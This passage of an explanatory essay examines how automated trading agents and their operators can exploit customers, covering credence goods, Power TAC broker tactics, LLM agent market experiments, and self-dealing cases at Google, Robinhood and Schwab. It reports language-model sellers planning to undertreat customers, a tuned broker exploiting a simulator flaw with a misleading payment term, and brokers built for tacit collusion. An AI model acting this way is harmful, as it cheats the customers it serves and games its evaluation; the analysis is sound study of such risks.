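Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect beforehand, and wine as an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. Buyers of a credence good may never be able to judge it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines credence goods as those where an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs. Car repair is the standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but not whether a cheaper repair would have fixed it.

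Battery trading fits this description well, because even after the credit arrives, the household does not know what better trading would have earned. An aggregator is supposed to be on the household's side, but like the expert in these models, it is also a seller. The service it sells is the trading itself, and it can cheat in the same three ways as a mechanic. It can do too little (undertreatment), do too much, such as wearing out the battery to collect a fee on each trade (overtreatment), or charge for work it did not do (overcharging).

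*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) works through the theory with simple numbers. A customer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and fixing it is worth $10 to her. A small repair costs the expert $2 and fixes only the small problem. A big repair costs $6 and fixes either. Only the expert knows which repair she needs. Several experts compete for customers, and prices are in whole dollars.

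| Rule | Prices that competition produces | What the expert does | Customer's average gain | Expert's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 for a big repair | Always makes the small repair and bills for the big one | $2 | $1 |
| Customer can see which repair she got | $3 small, $7 big | Makes the right repair | $5 | $1 |
| Expert must cure the problem | $5 for a big repair | Cures every problem and always bills $5 | $5 | $1 |

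With no rule, customers expect to be cheated and will pay only $3. Half of them are not cured, so the average gain is half of $10, minus $3, or $2. When the customer can see which repair she got, the expert can still recommend the more profitable one, so the prices have to make both repairs equally profitable. At $3 and $7, the expert makes $1 on either repair and has no reason to misdiagnose. The diagnosis is then honest if we assume that an expert with no reason to lie tells the truth. Customers would leave an expert whose profit differed between the repairs for one whose profit did not, provided they understood why the difference mattered.

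Dulleck and Kerschbamer generalize this with a model in which the market prevents expert fraud at no cost if customers are alike, the same expert diagnoses and repairs the fault, and either customers can see which repair they got or the expert is liable if it doesn't fix the fault. In the first row of the table, experts compete just as hard as in the other two, and customers are just as free to go elsewhere. Competition there drives the price down to $3, but experts still cheat because customers cannot tell an honest expert from a dishonest one.

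This kind of cheating is common in practice. In a field experiment that Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel published in 2020, a test patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 28% recommended treatment anyway. A real patient who accepted a filling would have had no toothache afterwards and might well have recommended the dentist to friends. Other researchers have documented fraud by garages, computer repairers and taxi drivers. In laboratory experiments where people played customers and experts, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability helped a great deal but letting customers see which treatment they had received helped little.

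Customers could also use agents to spot cheating. Erlei and Meub ran markets in which four custom agents traded with four seller agents for 16 rounds, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When the sellers had instructions to maximize their own payoff, the customer agents stayed away at first, but nearly all of them bought from the fourth round on because prices had fallen. They responded to the price, not to what the sellers stood to gain by cheating. The sellers still planned to undertreat almost every customer with a big problem.

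Customers earned less when their agents could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, although this should have helped them. The four customers together earned $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with $160 when sellers were anonymous and the $102 they would have earned by never buying. When the sellers had no stated objective, recognition raised customers' earnings from $103 to $184. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model, and newer models may reason better about a seller's incentives. But the agents had correctly answered questions about the rules, so misunderstanding the rules does not explain why they kept returning to sellers who had cheated them.

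### When comparison restores discipline

Defenders of the switching argument can reply that customers could pool their records. One household needs about two years of credits to detect a $12 difference between operators. If 100 similar households with each operator pool their records for a single month, the standard error of the difference falls to $15 × √(2/100), or about $2, which makes a $12 gap easy to detect. This calculation assumes that the $15 of variation is specific to each home. Shared variation, such as a hot week that raises everyone's income, affects both groups and largely cancels out.

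Pooling customers' records works best where many customers want the same measurable thing in the same market, as battery owners in one city mostly do. The households need similar batteries and reserve settings, or the comparison will favor the operator whose customers bought the biggest systems. The figures should also come from the meter and the bill, since a disloyal operator could skew its own reports. Pooled records are much less useful for choosing books, because the best result differs by reader.

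A comparison service can turn such records into a ranking that customers will read. It has to be independent, because a service that earns commissions from the operators it ranks has a conflict of interest itself. Operators will also work toward whatever the service measures. If it ranks them by credits alone, they can rank higher by running batteries harder and leaving less charge for outages.

Repeated trade can keep an operator honest even if few customers are watching. Suppose an honest operator earns $5 a month from each household, and 2% of households leave each month for unrelated reasons. The average household stays 50 months and brings in $250. An operator that also takes $12 in secret earns $17 a month from each household and reaches $250 in less than 15 months. The secret cut therefore becomes unprofitable once it raises monthly departures from 2% to about 7%, or one extra household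 in 20. A critical newspaper story might cause that many to leave.

But those households must leave because of the cheating. If customers quit after any disappointing month, honest operators lose them too and gain nothing from honesty. The relationship must also have no known end. In Erlei and Meub's theoretical analysis, a self-interested expert cheats in the last round because there is no later business to protect. Customers expect that, so a good reputation is worth nothing in the round before, and the expert cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An operator that is about to leave the market or sell its customer accounts is in a similar position.

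Customers could also choose an agent by its objective instead of its results. In an earlier experiment by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a language model whose objective customers could read. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the model less than a human expert. In a real market, customers would need proof that the agent follows its published objective.

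Comparing operators reveals only the differences between them. If every aggregator in a city kept $12 of each household's $72, the pooled records would show no gap, and a household that switched would lose the same $12 to its new operator.

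## How competing brokers treated customers in Power TAC

Comparing operators helps customers only if at least one offers a better deal, which competition is supposed to produce. The Power Trading Agent Competition, or Power TAC, tested how automated electricity sellers, called brokers, behave when customers are free to leave. University teams wrote the brokers and ran them against each other in annual tournaments from 2013 to 2022. Several teams then published detailed accounts of their tactics.

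A broker sells electricity to simulated households and businesses, and its score is its own profit. It trades with these customers but doesn't represent them, so a broker that overcharges a household is bargaining hard, not being disloyal. The tournaments therefore show which contract terms software comes up with when it pursues profit, but they don't measure how often agents betray the people they represent. These terms matter to households with batteries because many of the companies that trade for them also sell them power.

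### How a game works

*The 2017 Power Trading Agent Competition* (Ketter, Collins and de Weerdt, 2017) sets out the rules. A game covers about 60 simulated days at five seconds per simulated hour, so it lasts about two hours. All customers start on a fairly unattractive tariff from a "default broker", which represents the old monopoly utility. They can return to this tariff at any time, so its price limits what the competing brokers can charge.

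The brokers trade in three markets. In the tariff market, they publish contracts, which reach customers every six simulated hours. A contract's price can be fixed or vary by hour, and the contract can also include a daily charge, a sign-up payment, and a fee for leaving before a minimum period ends. In the wholesale market, brokers buy the electricity their customers will use, through 24 successive auctions for each hour of delivery. The balancing market then supplies whatever a broker failed to buy, at a price that *Bidding in Smart Grid PDAs* (2019) describes as a penalty for being out of balance.

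The 2015 version of Power TAC simulated about 57,000 customers, including 7,000 small producers such as solar farms (Urieli and Stone, 2016, *An MDP-Based Winning Approach to Autonomous Power Trading*). These customers ignore most new tariffs. Each has an inertia, *I*, and skips a round of offers with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ) × *I*, where *n* is the number of earlier rounds. If *I* is 0.8, every customer compares tariffs in the first round, 60% do so in the second, 40% in the third and 30% in the fourth, and the share then falls toward 20%. A good offer made in the first few hours therefore reaches far more customers than the same offer made a week later.

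A customer that does compare tariffs adds up what each would cost over the time it expects to stay. The total includes energy, daily charges, sign-up payments, any exit fee due on the customer's current tariff, and the new tariff's exit fee, which counts in full for a long commitment and in part for a short one. The tariff's score is the saving as a fraction of the default tariff's cost, minus a penalty for inconveniences such as hourly prices.

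A customer picks a tariff with probability proportional to e^(λ*u*), where *u* is the tariff's score, so it favors higher scores but sometimes picks a lower one. A higher λ makes customers more likely to pick the highest-scoring tariff. With λ at 10 and two tariffs scoring 0.20 and 0.10, 73% of customers choose the better one.

The broker with the most money in the bank at the end wins the game. Each tournament includes games with different numbers of brokers. For each game size, the organizers measure how many standard deviations a broker's profit is above or below the average. They rank brokers by the sum across game sizes and do not score them on what customers paid.

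Simulated customers are a poor guide to how many real people would fall for a tactic. They read every term of the tariffs they compare and put the exit fee into a formula, which few people do. They also can't complain to a regulator or warn their neighbors, as real customers might. The tournaments are better evidence about how sellers behave, because the teams had a strong incentive to look for profitable tactics and could use any that the rules allowed.

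### AgentUDE and the exit fee

AgentUDE, the newest entrant, won the 2014 tournament. Its developers said that no broker had used its main tactic before. AgentUDE attached an exit fee to its tariff when that tariff was the cheapest on the market, and left the fee off otherwise. The low price attracted customers and provoked other brokers to cut their own prices. Customers who then left for a cheaper rival had to pay AgentUDE the exit fee. This switching was part of the strategy, which Urieli and Stone also describe as provoking customers to switch and pay.

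Suppose a household uses 10 kWh a day for 60 days. One broker offers 9 cents per kWh with a $5 fee for leaving early, and another offers 10 cents with no fee. The 9-cent tariff costs $54, or $59 with the fee, and the 10-cent tariff costs $60, so the 9-cent tariff is the better choice either way. After 20 days, a rival offers 6 cents.

| What the household does | First 20 days | Exit fee | Last 40 days | Total |
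|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 9-cent tariff and stays | $18 | $0 | $36 | $54 |
| Takes the 9-cent tariff, then switches to 6 cents | $18 | $5 | $24 | $47 |
| Takes the 10-cent tariff, then switches to 6 cents | $20 | $0 | $24 | $44 |

The household on the 9-cent tariff is right to switch, but it ends up paying $3 more than if it had started on the more expensive tariff, because it saved $2 on energy in the first 20 days and then paid $5 to leave. If the rival had offered 8 cents instead of 6, switching would have saved $4 and cost $5, so a household that forgot the fee would have been $1 worse off by switching. Power TAC's customers take the fee into account, but some would still switch because their choices are partly random.

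The developers reported in one passage that exit fees and a related "bonus payment" supplied about 20% of AgentUDE's cash, and in another that they supplied about 25%. They did not separate the two kinds of payment. They also reported that wholesale costs differed little between brokers, which supports their view that AgentUDE won the tournament because of its tariffs.

The tactic earned more when competition was stronger. Fees made up a larger share of AgentUDE's cash in the games with the most brokers. In three-broker games, it collected the most in fees against rivals with attractive tariffs, because customers had more reason to leave. AgentUDE therefore made money from customers' freedom to switch, which should discipline a seller. Customers as a group may still have paid less overall, since AgentUDE's low prices pushed other brokers to lower theirs. The developers measured the broker's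 income but not its customers' total bills, so their results cannot show whether they did.

The 2017 rules still allow exit fees, and the main changes Power TAC announced for 2016, 2017 and 2018 concerned other matters, such as network charges and the wholesale market.

The rules do prevent one abuse, in which a broker lures customers with a low price, swaps in a higher one and charges them for leaving. When a broker replaces a tariff, its customers can leave without paying the new tariff's exit fee. Power TAC's *Tariff Market*, an early description of the market, already includes this protection and also halves the inertia of the affected customers. The 2017 rules reduce their inertia to zero, so all of them compare tariffs again before they use any power under the new terms.

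### A payment that customers could not collect

Maxon15 won the 2015 competition by publishing tariffs with inflated prices and promising a large payment to any customer who unsubscribed in less than an hour. Because the simulation moves in one-hour steps, no customer could leave that quickly. But a flaw in the simulator led customers to count the payment as if they could collect it, so they signed up and paid the inflated prices.

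The flaw affected the three-broker games. Maxon15's score in those games was 1.99 standard deviations above the average, compared with 0.61 in games with 11 brokers and 0.80 in games with nine. The day after the finals, eight of the teams played another 70 games, each with four brokers, on a corrected simulator. TacTex'15, the runner-up, earned 15.0 million in the game's currency and Maxon15 earned 10.7 million. Urieli and Stone built TacTex'15, so they had a stake in this account, but they report that the organizers confirmed the exploit.

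The organizers did not disqualify Maxon15. The explanation was that nobody had intended the exploit and that it came from automatic tuning of the broker's parameters just before the finals. If so, tuning for profit produced a misleading contract term that nobody had asked for. This is only one case, and it depended on a programming error in the simulated customers. But people make comparable errors when they sign up for a discount whose conditions they will never meet.

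### Copying a rival's prices

The 2013 runner-up, cwiBroker, came from the Dutch research institute CWI. In *A Successful Broker Agent for Power TAC*, Liefers, Hoogland and La Poutré argue that brokers earn most if they all publish tariffs that are "very profitable to them, but unfavourable for customers". They expected this to work best with few brokers, because a single low-priced rival can start a price war, so they wrote a special strategy for two-broker games.

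cwiBroker's strategy was inspired by tit-for-tat, a rule for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. cwiBroker began with a fairly low price to win some customers. It undercut the rival's next two tariffs and then matched the rival's price from then on, within a fixed minimum and maximum. The rival therefore gained no lasting advantage by cutting its price, and when it raised its price, cwiBroker did too. The developers' stated aim was tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any agreement or communication.

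Copying prices worked best against INAOEBroker02, whose prices were high. cwiBroker took only 47% of the market, while other brokers took at least 89% against the same opponent, but cwiBroker made a much larger profit than any of them. Because INAOEBroker02 didn't compete hard, copying its prices removed the competition that customers would otherwise have had. But INAOEBroker02 was an exceptionally weak opponent. It finished last by a wide margin after running up enormous fees for publishing tariffs, so this result is little evidence of how copying would fare against a competent seller.

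Copying did not restrain the aggressive brokers. cwiBroker attracted 2% of the market against AstonTAC and almost none against TacTex, the eventual champion. TacTex made a profit from its customers, but AstonTAC did not.

cwiBroker still had the higher score in five of its six two-broker games. Part of its success came from the wholesale market, where it bought large amounts of electricity in the first auction for each hour and resold the surplus to its rivals at a higher price. Its tournament result is therefore weak evidence about how profitable the copying was. The design is more informative, because the developers wrote down in advance that their broker should seek prices that were bad for customers, and nothing in the rules forbade it.

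### Prices and profits as brokers join

*TacTex 13* (Urieli and Stone, 2014) describes how the broker TacTex chose which tariff to publish. For each tariff in a set of candidates, the broker estimated how many customers would switch to it, how much electricity they would use over the following week, and what that electricity would cost. It published the tariff with the highest predicted profit, unless it predicted a higher profit from publishing nothing.

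In two-broker games, this calculation gave TacTex an average price of 8.8 cents per kWh, compared with 9.5 for cwiBroker and 7.1 for MLLBroker, which came third. With four brokers, TacTex used the same calculation and charged much less. Urieli and Stone put the price cut at 66.6%, which seems too high. TacTex's income fell only from 1.97 to 1.28 times its costs while its wholesale prices stayed about the same, which suggests a cut of roughly a third. TacTex still had the same objective, and cut its prices because customers had more alternatives.

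Average profits per game fell steeply as more brokers took part. The figures below are in the game's currency. The 2013 figures are each broker's total score divided by the number of games on its schedule.

| Tournament | Brokers per game | TacTex | Leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 | 2,976,000 | 2,246,000 (cwiBroker) |
| 2013 | 4 | 675,000 | 610,000 (cwiBroker) |
| 2013 | 7 | −176,000 | 162,000 (cwiBroker) |
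| 2015 | 3 | 923,000 | 1,158,000 (AgentUDE) |
| 2015 | 9 | 118,000 | 89,000 (CUHKTac) |
| 2015 | 11 | 49,000 | 56,000 (CUHKTac) |

TacTex lost a few games to connection failures in both tournaments, so some of its averages are too low. The 2015 row for three-broker games leaves out Maxon15, which made its profit of 1.79 million with the help of the flaw. About half of AgentUDE's profit in that row came from one game in which a rival had crashed or was not working.

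Each broker would earn less in a larger game even if prices stayed the same, because more brokers would be sharing the same customers. But total profits also fell. Adding up the 2015 averages for all 11 brokers gives a combined profit of about 2.2 million for a typical three-broker game and a combined loss of about 500,000 for an 11-broker game. This is good evidence that competition moved money from brokers to customers. Brokers could keep charging prices that lost money because a Power TAC game lasts only 60 days, but companies in a real market would eventually have to raise their prices or close.

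### Who gains from a lower peak

The best evidence that brokers can benefit their customers concerns time-of-use tariffs. In *Autonomous Electricity Trading Using Time-of-Use Tariffs in a Competitive Market* (Urieli and Stone, 2016), a broker started from its most profitable flat price, then repeatedly made small changes to the price of each hour of the day in whichever direction raised its predicted profit. Power tends to cost more to generate when demand is high, so the tariff charged more at busy hours. Simulated customers moved some use to cheaper hours if the saving outweighed the discomfort.

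Urieli and Stone ran 200 games against each of the top two brokers of 2014, AgentUDE and cwiBroker, and compared the results with games in which their broker used only flat prices. The table shows how time-of-use pricing changed the results.

| Rival | Peak demand | Average price, all customers | Their broker's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentUDE | −15.3% | −1.0% | +1.6% | +25.3% |
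| cwiBroker | −15.1% | −8.5% | −8.1% | −27.6% |

Peak demand fell by about 15% in both cases, and wholesale electricity became cheaper. When the rival was cwiBroker, which competed hard on price, customers received most of the benefit. When it was AgentUDE, prices hardly moved, and AgentUDE itself gained the most because it bought cheaper electricity without changing its flat tariffs. The price figures do not include the discomfort of, for example, running a washing machine at night.

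A simpler pricing method would have served customers better when the broker competed against AgentUDE. In another version of the experiment, the broker charged its predicted wholesale cost for each hour plus a fixed margin. Its customers paid 9.8 cents per kWh on average, compared with 10.5 under the profit-maximizing tariff, and peak demand fell slightly more. But the broker's profit was 12% lower, so a developer who wanted to win would have rejected this version. Against cwiBroker, customers paid almost the same price under both methods.

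A rule change in 2016 gave every broker a reason to reduce peaks in demand. Until then, brokers had paid for network use according to how much electricity they delivered. From 2016, they paid for each customer's connection and for their customers' contribution to the hours of highest demand. Maxon16 won that year, and in *Maxon16*, Urban and Conen attribute the win mainly to its tariffs. Some of these charged more at peak times, and others charged more per kWh as a customer's use rose. COLDPower, which came second, was the only other broker to offer anything but flat tariffs. The result suggests that brokers respond when they have to pay for a problem they cause.

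Maxon16 set prices less generously. It opened about 20% above a baseline of its recent cost per kWh plus a margin, and looked for a lower price only if enough customers went elsewhere to bring its market share below a target.

Maxon16 gave its largest discount to customers with batteries and other storage, charging them a third of the baseline price. It was prepared to lose money on their electricity because it could offer control of their devices to the network company for balancing supply and demand. The arrangement resembles a virtual power plant. Customers could not tell from the discount how much this control was worth to the broker.

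### Later tournaments and language-model agents

AgentUDE won again in 2017 and 2018, Mertacor won in 2019, and TUC TAC won in 2020. VidyutVanika, from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, won the last two tournaments, finishing ahead of TUC_TAC22 and Mertacor22 in 2022. Power TAC's *Overview for round : PowerTAC 2022 Finals* (2023) lists only five brokers, playing in groups of five, three and two. A June 2026 copy of Power TAC's website lists no later tournament.

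More recent research has put language models into household energy markets, in one case as agents for the households themselves. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) simulated a neighborhood where ten households with solar panels sold electricity to ten without. Households that failed to trade with a neighbor dealt with the utility, which sold at 20 cents per kWh and bought at 10. Any price in between was better for both sides than dealing with the utility.

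Each household's agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model now well behind the best. In each of 100 rounds, the agent saw its own bids and rewards from the last ten rounds and chose a new price to maximize its household's gains over future rounds. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and priced every trade midway between the last matched bid and the last matched offer.

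The price rose from about 14 cents per kWh to about 18 and was still rising at the end. This reduced a buyer's savings compared with the utility from about 6 cents per kWh to 2, and raised a seller's gain from about 4 cents to 8. Lotfi and colleagues explain that the sellers' agents kept testing slightly higher prices, while the buyers' agents kept their bids high because a failed trade would mean paying the utility 20 cents. The volume traded stayed about the same, so the sellers' gains came from the buyers.

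Lotfi and colleagues compare the final price with an equilibrium of 15 cents, halfway between the utility's two prices. That benchmark is less firm than it looks. If equal numbers of buyers and sellers trade equal amounts and everyone names the same price, a buyer who bids less fails to trade. No single buyer can therefore gain by bidding lower, whether the shared price is 15 cents or 18.

A simple learning program is a better comparison. It mostly repeats whichever price has paid best so far and sometimes tries another at random. When every household used it, the price settled at about 16.5 cents. With the language models, buyers were therefore paying about 1.5 cents more per kWh by the end. But the language models completed many more trades during the first 40 rounds, while the simple program was still learning, and each of those trades benefited both households.

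None of the buyers' agents was disloyal. Each accepted a small saving rather than none, which is reasonable for one household in one round. Buyers would have done better if all their agents had refused to pay more than 15 cents, but that would have required a buyers' cartel or tacit cooperation.

A buyer would also have trouble noticing the problem from a bill. A household that buys 240 kWh a month pays $9.60 more at 18 cents than at 14, but its bill would still show a saving of $4.80 compared with the utility's price.

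## When the operator profits from its customers' trades

The agents in that simulated neighborhood served only their households. A real agent has an operator, which can use its authority over a customer's trades to benefit itself or its affiliates, a practice lawyers call self-dealing. It takes several forms, most of which leave the customer's statement looking normal.

The simplest way for an operator to profit from its customers' trades is to keep part of the price, like the operator that took $12 of a household's $72 without any right to it. The household's statement shows only the $60 credit.

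An operator can also trade against its customer by taking the other side of a trade itself. Suppose it buys the household's energy at five o'clock for 25 cents per kWh, the market price at that hour, because it expects to resell it for 30 cents at seven. Over the month the household loses the same $12. The household's statement shows real sales at the published price, so checking every line against market data would reveal no error.

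Sometimes an outside buyer pays the operator for a customer's business. One buyer offers 30 cents, and another offers 28 cents plus a cent for the operator. Sending the month's energy to the second buyer earns the operator $2.40 and costs the household $4.80. The household's statement shows sales at 28 cents, but not the better offer or the payment to the operator.

Some purchases can also earn the operator more than others. In Riedl and Desai's shopping example, the agent bought an item at $450 when the same item was available at $425. If the seller charging $450 pays an 8% commission and the other pays 2%, the operator earns $36 instead of $8.50. The receipt shows a purchase within the shopper's $500 limit.

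This conflict of interest is hardest to judge when customers compete with each other. Suppose an operator controls 200 batteries in a district where the wires can carry the output of only 100 during the hour when power sells for 30 cents per kWh. It keeps 10% of the revenue (3 cents per kWh) under its older contracts and 30% (9 cents) under its newer ones. If it always picks the newer contracts, the other households' statements show no sale that evening, just as they would if their batteries had been empty. One missed evening is no sign of disloyalty, because some households had to miss out. The operator could take the households in turn, but it would need to commit to that rule beforehand, since afterwards it could find a reason for almost any choice.

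### Google's advertising auctions

Google has worked for both sides of the same trade. Google Ads, formerly called AdWords, bids for ad space on behalf of small shops and other advertisers. Newspapers and other publishers sell much of that space through AdX, an exchange Google also owns, and manage it with DFP, another Google product.

For years AdX ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the next-highest bid. AdTech Explained's *Google's Project Bernanke Explained* gives an example in which Google Ads submits bids of $20 and $16 for two advertisers, and the $20 bidder wins and pays $16. Google Ads controls both the winning bid and the bid that sets the price.

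Project Bernanke was a confidential Google program that changed such bids. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from lawsuits by the US government and a group of states led by Texas, so the figures here are the plaintiffs' allegations. HackerNoon's *Google manipulates its fees to keep more high value impressions* reproduces an example from the federal complaint, with prices per thousand showings of an ad. Google Ads raised its highest bid from $0.95 to $1.20 and lowered its second bid from $0.83 to $0.48. The raised bid won auctions that Google's advertisers would otherwise have lost to a rival's bid or to the publisher's minimum price. When only Google's advertisers had bid, the lowered second bid became the price, and the publisher received $0.48 instead of $0.83, a cut of 42%.

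Mi3's *Three ways 17 US states say Google fleeced billions advertisers and publishers* describes an example from the states' complaint in which the carmaker Ford wins an auction and pays $18 for ad space priced at $9. The newspaper receives $7.20 after Google's 20% fee. Google puts the other $9 into a pool, which it uses to raise the bids of advertisers who would otherwise lose. The states also allege that Google's own analysis found that Bernanke cut publishers' revenues by more than 40%.

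An agent that buys at $9 and bills $18 has made a secret profit, like the widget buyer in Riedl and Desai's example. Ford might still have had no objection to its $18 invoice. If the second-highest bid was $18, an ordinary auction would have cost Ford the same, and the newspaper bore the whole loss. The pool also moved money between Google's customers, so Ford's $9 could have helped another carmaker win the next auction.

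Google acknowledged in court that it did not disclose the details of Bernanke to publishers, according to ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims*. It denied having an unfair advantage and called the program "comparable to data maintained by other buying tools". PYMNTS's *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads, Revealed* reports that outside advertisers did not know about the program either. Its name became public only because Google failed to redact it in a document it filed.

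Google's reply about data does not explain why it could keep the $9, even temporarily. A better defense might be that the pool bought more ads for its advertisers as a group. That could be true, but customers could not check it. AdExchanger's *What pubs and ad tech really think of Google's Project Bernanke* likewise complained that the lack of transparency left publishers and advertisers struggling to work out who had benefited.

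Another Google program, Poirot, shows why an operator's profit is not always proof of disloyalty. Poirot lowered the bids that Google's tool for larger advertisers placed on exchanges that did not run second-price auctions. This was sensible, because a buyer who pays its own bid should bid less than the ad is worth to it. Google's *Poirot v2.0* (2018), an internal document that became a trial exhibit, reports that a new version raised the surplus from ads on rival exchanges by 8.8%, while spending there fell by 19.7%. Google expected part of the savings to return to those exchanges, reducing the fall to 14.4%, and expected revenue at its own exchange and ad network to rise by 7.29%. If the surplus figure is right, both advertisers and Google benefited. An honest agent with no exchange of its own might have made the same change.

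### The 2025 ruling and the 2026 remedies

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and publishers' ad servers, and had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its ad server, DFP. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), Google had also adopted dozens of policies that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in its own favor. The judge rejected a separate claim about the networks through which advertisers buy ads. Her ruling concerned competition, so it did not settle whether Google had been disloyal to the small advertisers for whom it bid.

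In a New York case, Judge Kevin Castel also refused to let those advertisers sue as a class, according to Analysis Group's *In Re*. The consultancy has a stake in that account, since an economist affiliated with it served as an expert against the advertisers. She had objected that many of the disputed purchases were made on AdSense, another Google platform, not AdX.

The government wanted Google to sell AdX and give up DFP. In September 2026 Brinkema refused to order a sale and imposed rules of conduct instead. Montoya, who criticizes the decision, reports that AdWords may steer its bids to Google's own exchange and publisher tool only if advertisers have instructed it to pursue a return on investment that requires this. The US Department of Justice (2026) adds that Google agreed to stop discriminatory bidding by AdWords and to disclose how its auctions work. A monitor and a technical committee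 will oversee compliance for six years, although the plaintiffs had asked for 15. The orders on sharing data and working with rivals' products do not cover the buying tool for larger advertisers.

Judge Brinkema and her critics disagree about what a remedy must achieve. Montoya points to evidence that Google replaced one self-serving policy with another whenever customers objected. If so, banning particular conduct leaves Google with the same reason to look for a substitute. Brinkema considered a breakup too complex, and reasoned that courts do not order one as a way to ensure that a monopolist has no incentive to break the law again. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Commission, by contrast, says only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports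 that the Department of Justice has left open an appeal.

### Robinhood's order routing

Robinhood, an American share-trading app, charged its customers no commission and earned most of its revenue from trading firms that paid to receive and fill their orders. This practice, called payment for order flow, is legal in the United States if the broker discloses it and still seeks the best terms reasonably available to the customer. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in the order *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), and Robinhood settled without admitting or denying them.

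A trading firm that wants a broker's orders can pay the broker, or it can give the broker's customers a slightly better price than the best public quote, which brokers call "price improvement". At least one firm told Robinhood that large brokers typically obtained 80% of this money as price improvement for their customers and 20% as payment for themselves. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, with 20% going to its customers and 80% to itself.

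The SEC found that Robinhood explicitly offered to accept less for its customers in return for more for itself. In mid-2017 one firm refused to keep paying the high rate, and Robinhood stopped sending it orders.

The bias in Robinhood's order routing came from how it limited the firms that could receive orders, not from how its software chose among them. In 2017 the company built a program that sent each order to whichever firm had given the most price improvement on that stock over the past 30 days, but only firms that had agreed to Robinhood's rates were eligible. An auditor who examined only the program might have approved it, because its rule looks loyal to customers.

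In March 2019 Robinhood's own analysts concluded that customers would generally do better elsewhere on orders of more than 100 shares, even after paying the roughly $5 commission other brokers then charged. On orders of more than 500 shares, the average customer lost over $15 in price improvement compared with competitors. The SEC put customers' total loss at about $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood had 9 million approved accounts by then, so the loss averaged less than $4 per account, but it fell on customers who placed larger orders.

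None of those customers could have seen the loss on a trade confirmation. The confirmation would show no commission and often a price slightly better than the public quote, which looks like a good deal to anyone who doesn't know what prices other brokers obtained. Robinhood did state on its confirmations that it "may" receive payment for order flow, although those payments were its largest source of revenue.

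Until the autumn of 2018, a page on Robinhood's website about how it made money left out the payments. Staff also left them out when answering about 150 inquiries on the subject, and training documents told staff to "avoid" the topic. After journalists raised questions, Robinhood claimed that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. Its employees had begun comparing the figures that same month and found that most of Robinhood's were worse, but the claim stayed on the website until June 2019.

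Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty, which the SEC placed in a fund for harmed investors. It also had to hire an independent consultant to check, among other things, that it regularly compared its prices and payment rates with those of other brokers. The consultant's report is confidential, so customers must rely on the regulator to read it.

### Schwab's automated portfolios

Schwab's automated adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, is closer to a trading agent because it chose the investments itself. It charged no advisory fee. It put about 6% to nearly 30% of each portfolio in cash, depending on the customer's plan, and Schwab's affiliated bank lent that cash out at a higher rate than it paid the customer.

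Suppose a customer has $50,000 in the service, 10% of it in cash. If the bank pays the customer 0.2% on that $5,000 and earns 2.2% on it, the bank makes $100 a year, the same as an annual fee of 0.2% on the whole portfolio. The customer also gives up whatever the $5,000 might have earned in shares or bonds.

In its June 2022 order, the SEC found that between 2015 and 2018 Schwab had told customers that a disciplined method of building portfolios determined how much cash their portfolios held. Schwab's own analysis showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave customers with lower returns for the same risk. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, made up of a $135 million penalty and repaid gains with interest. Like Robinhood, they neither admitted nor denied the findings.

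A Schwab customer's statement was more complete than a Robinhood customer's because it listed the cash and the interest on it. But it could not show how the portfolio would have performed if Schwab had not owned a bank. The amount of cash alone was weak evidence, since a cautious portfolio can reasonably hold some. Schwab's internal analysis of what its choice was likely to cost customers was much stronger evidence.

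### Home batteries and shopping agents

There is clearer evidence that home battery operators have the opportunity for self-dealing than that they take it. Most of the Australian operators that the ACCC studied are electricity retailers, which also need power for their other customers. When wholesale prices spike, these retailers gain from draining a household's battery, even if the household would rather keep the charge. The complaint that AGL drained a customer's battery is much weaker evidence than the findings against Robinhood, because it is unclear whether the customer was worse off overall.

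A regulator would also find the loss harder to calculate. Shares in a given company are interchangeable and have a public quote throughout the trading day, so the SEC could compare Robinhood's prices with those of other brokers. Home batteries differ in charge, wear, location and how much backup power their owners want. To estimate what a retailer's conflict of interest cost a household, the regulator would need to know all of these, along with the retailer's own need for power at the time.

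Payments from merchants to shopping agents create the same conflict as payment for order flow. With the commissions in the earlier example, the operator gains $27.50 by making the shopper pay $25 more. The merchant can afford the higher commission partly because the agent brings it sales at a higher price. Charging every seller the same commission rate removes much of this bias, but not all, because 5% of $450 is still more than 5% of $425. The agent also still has a reason to ignore sellers that pay no commission.

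The experiment based on Greenwood's dishwasher example would test for this bias. The Robinhood findings suggest that the examiner should also check which sellers the agent can consider, because a fair ranking of only the merchants that pay can still leave out the best offer.

### What the payments pay for, and when disclosure is enough

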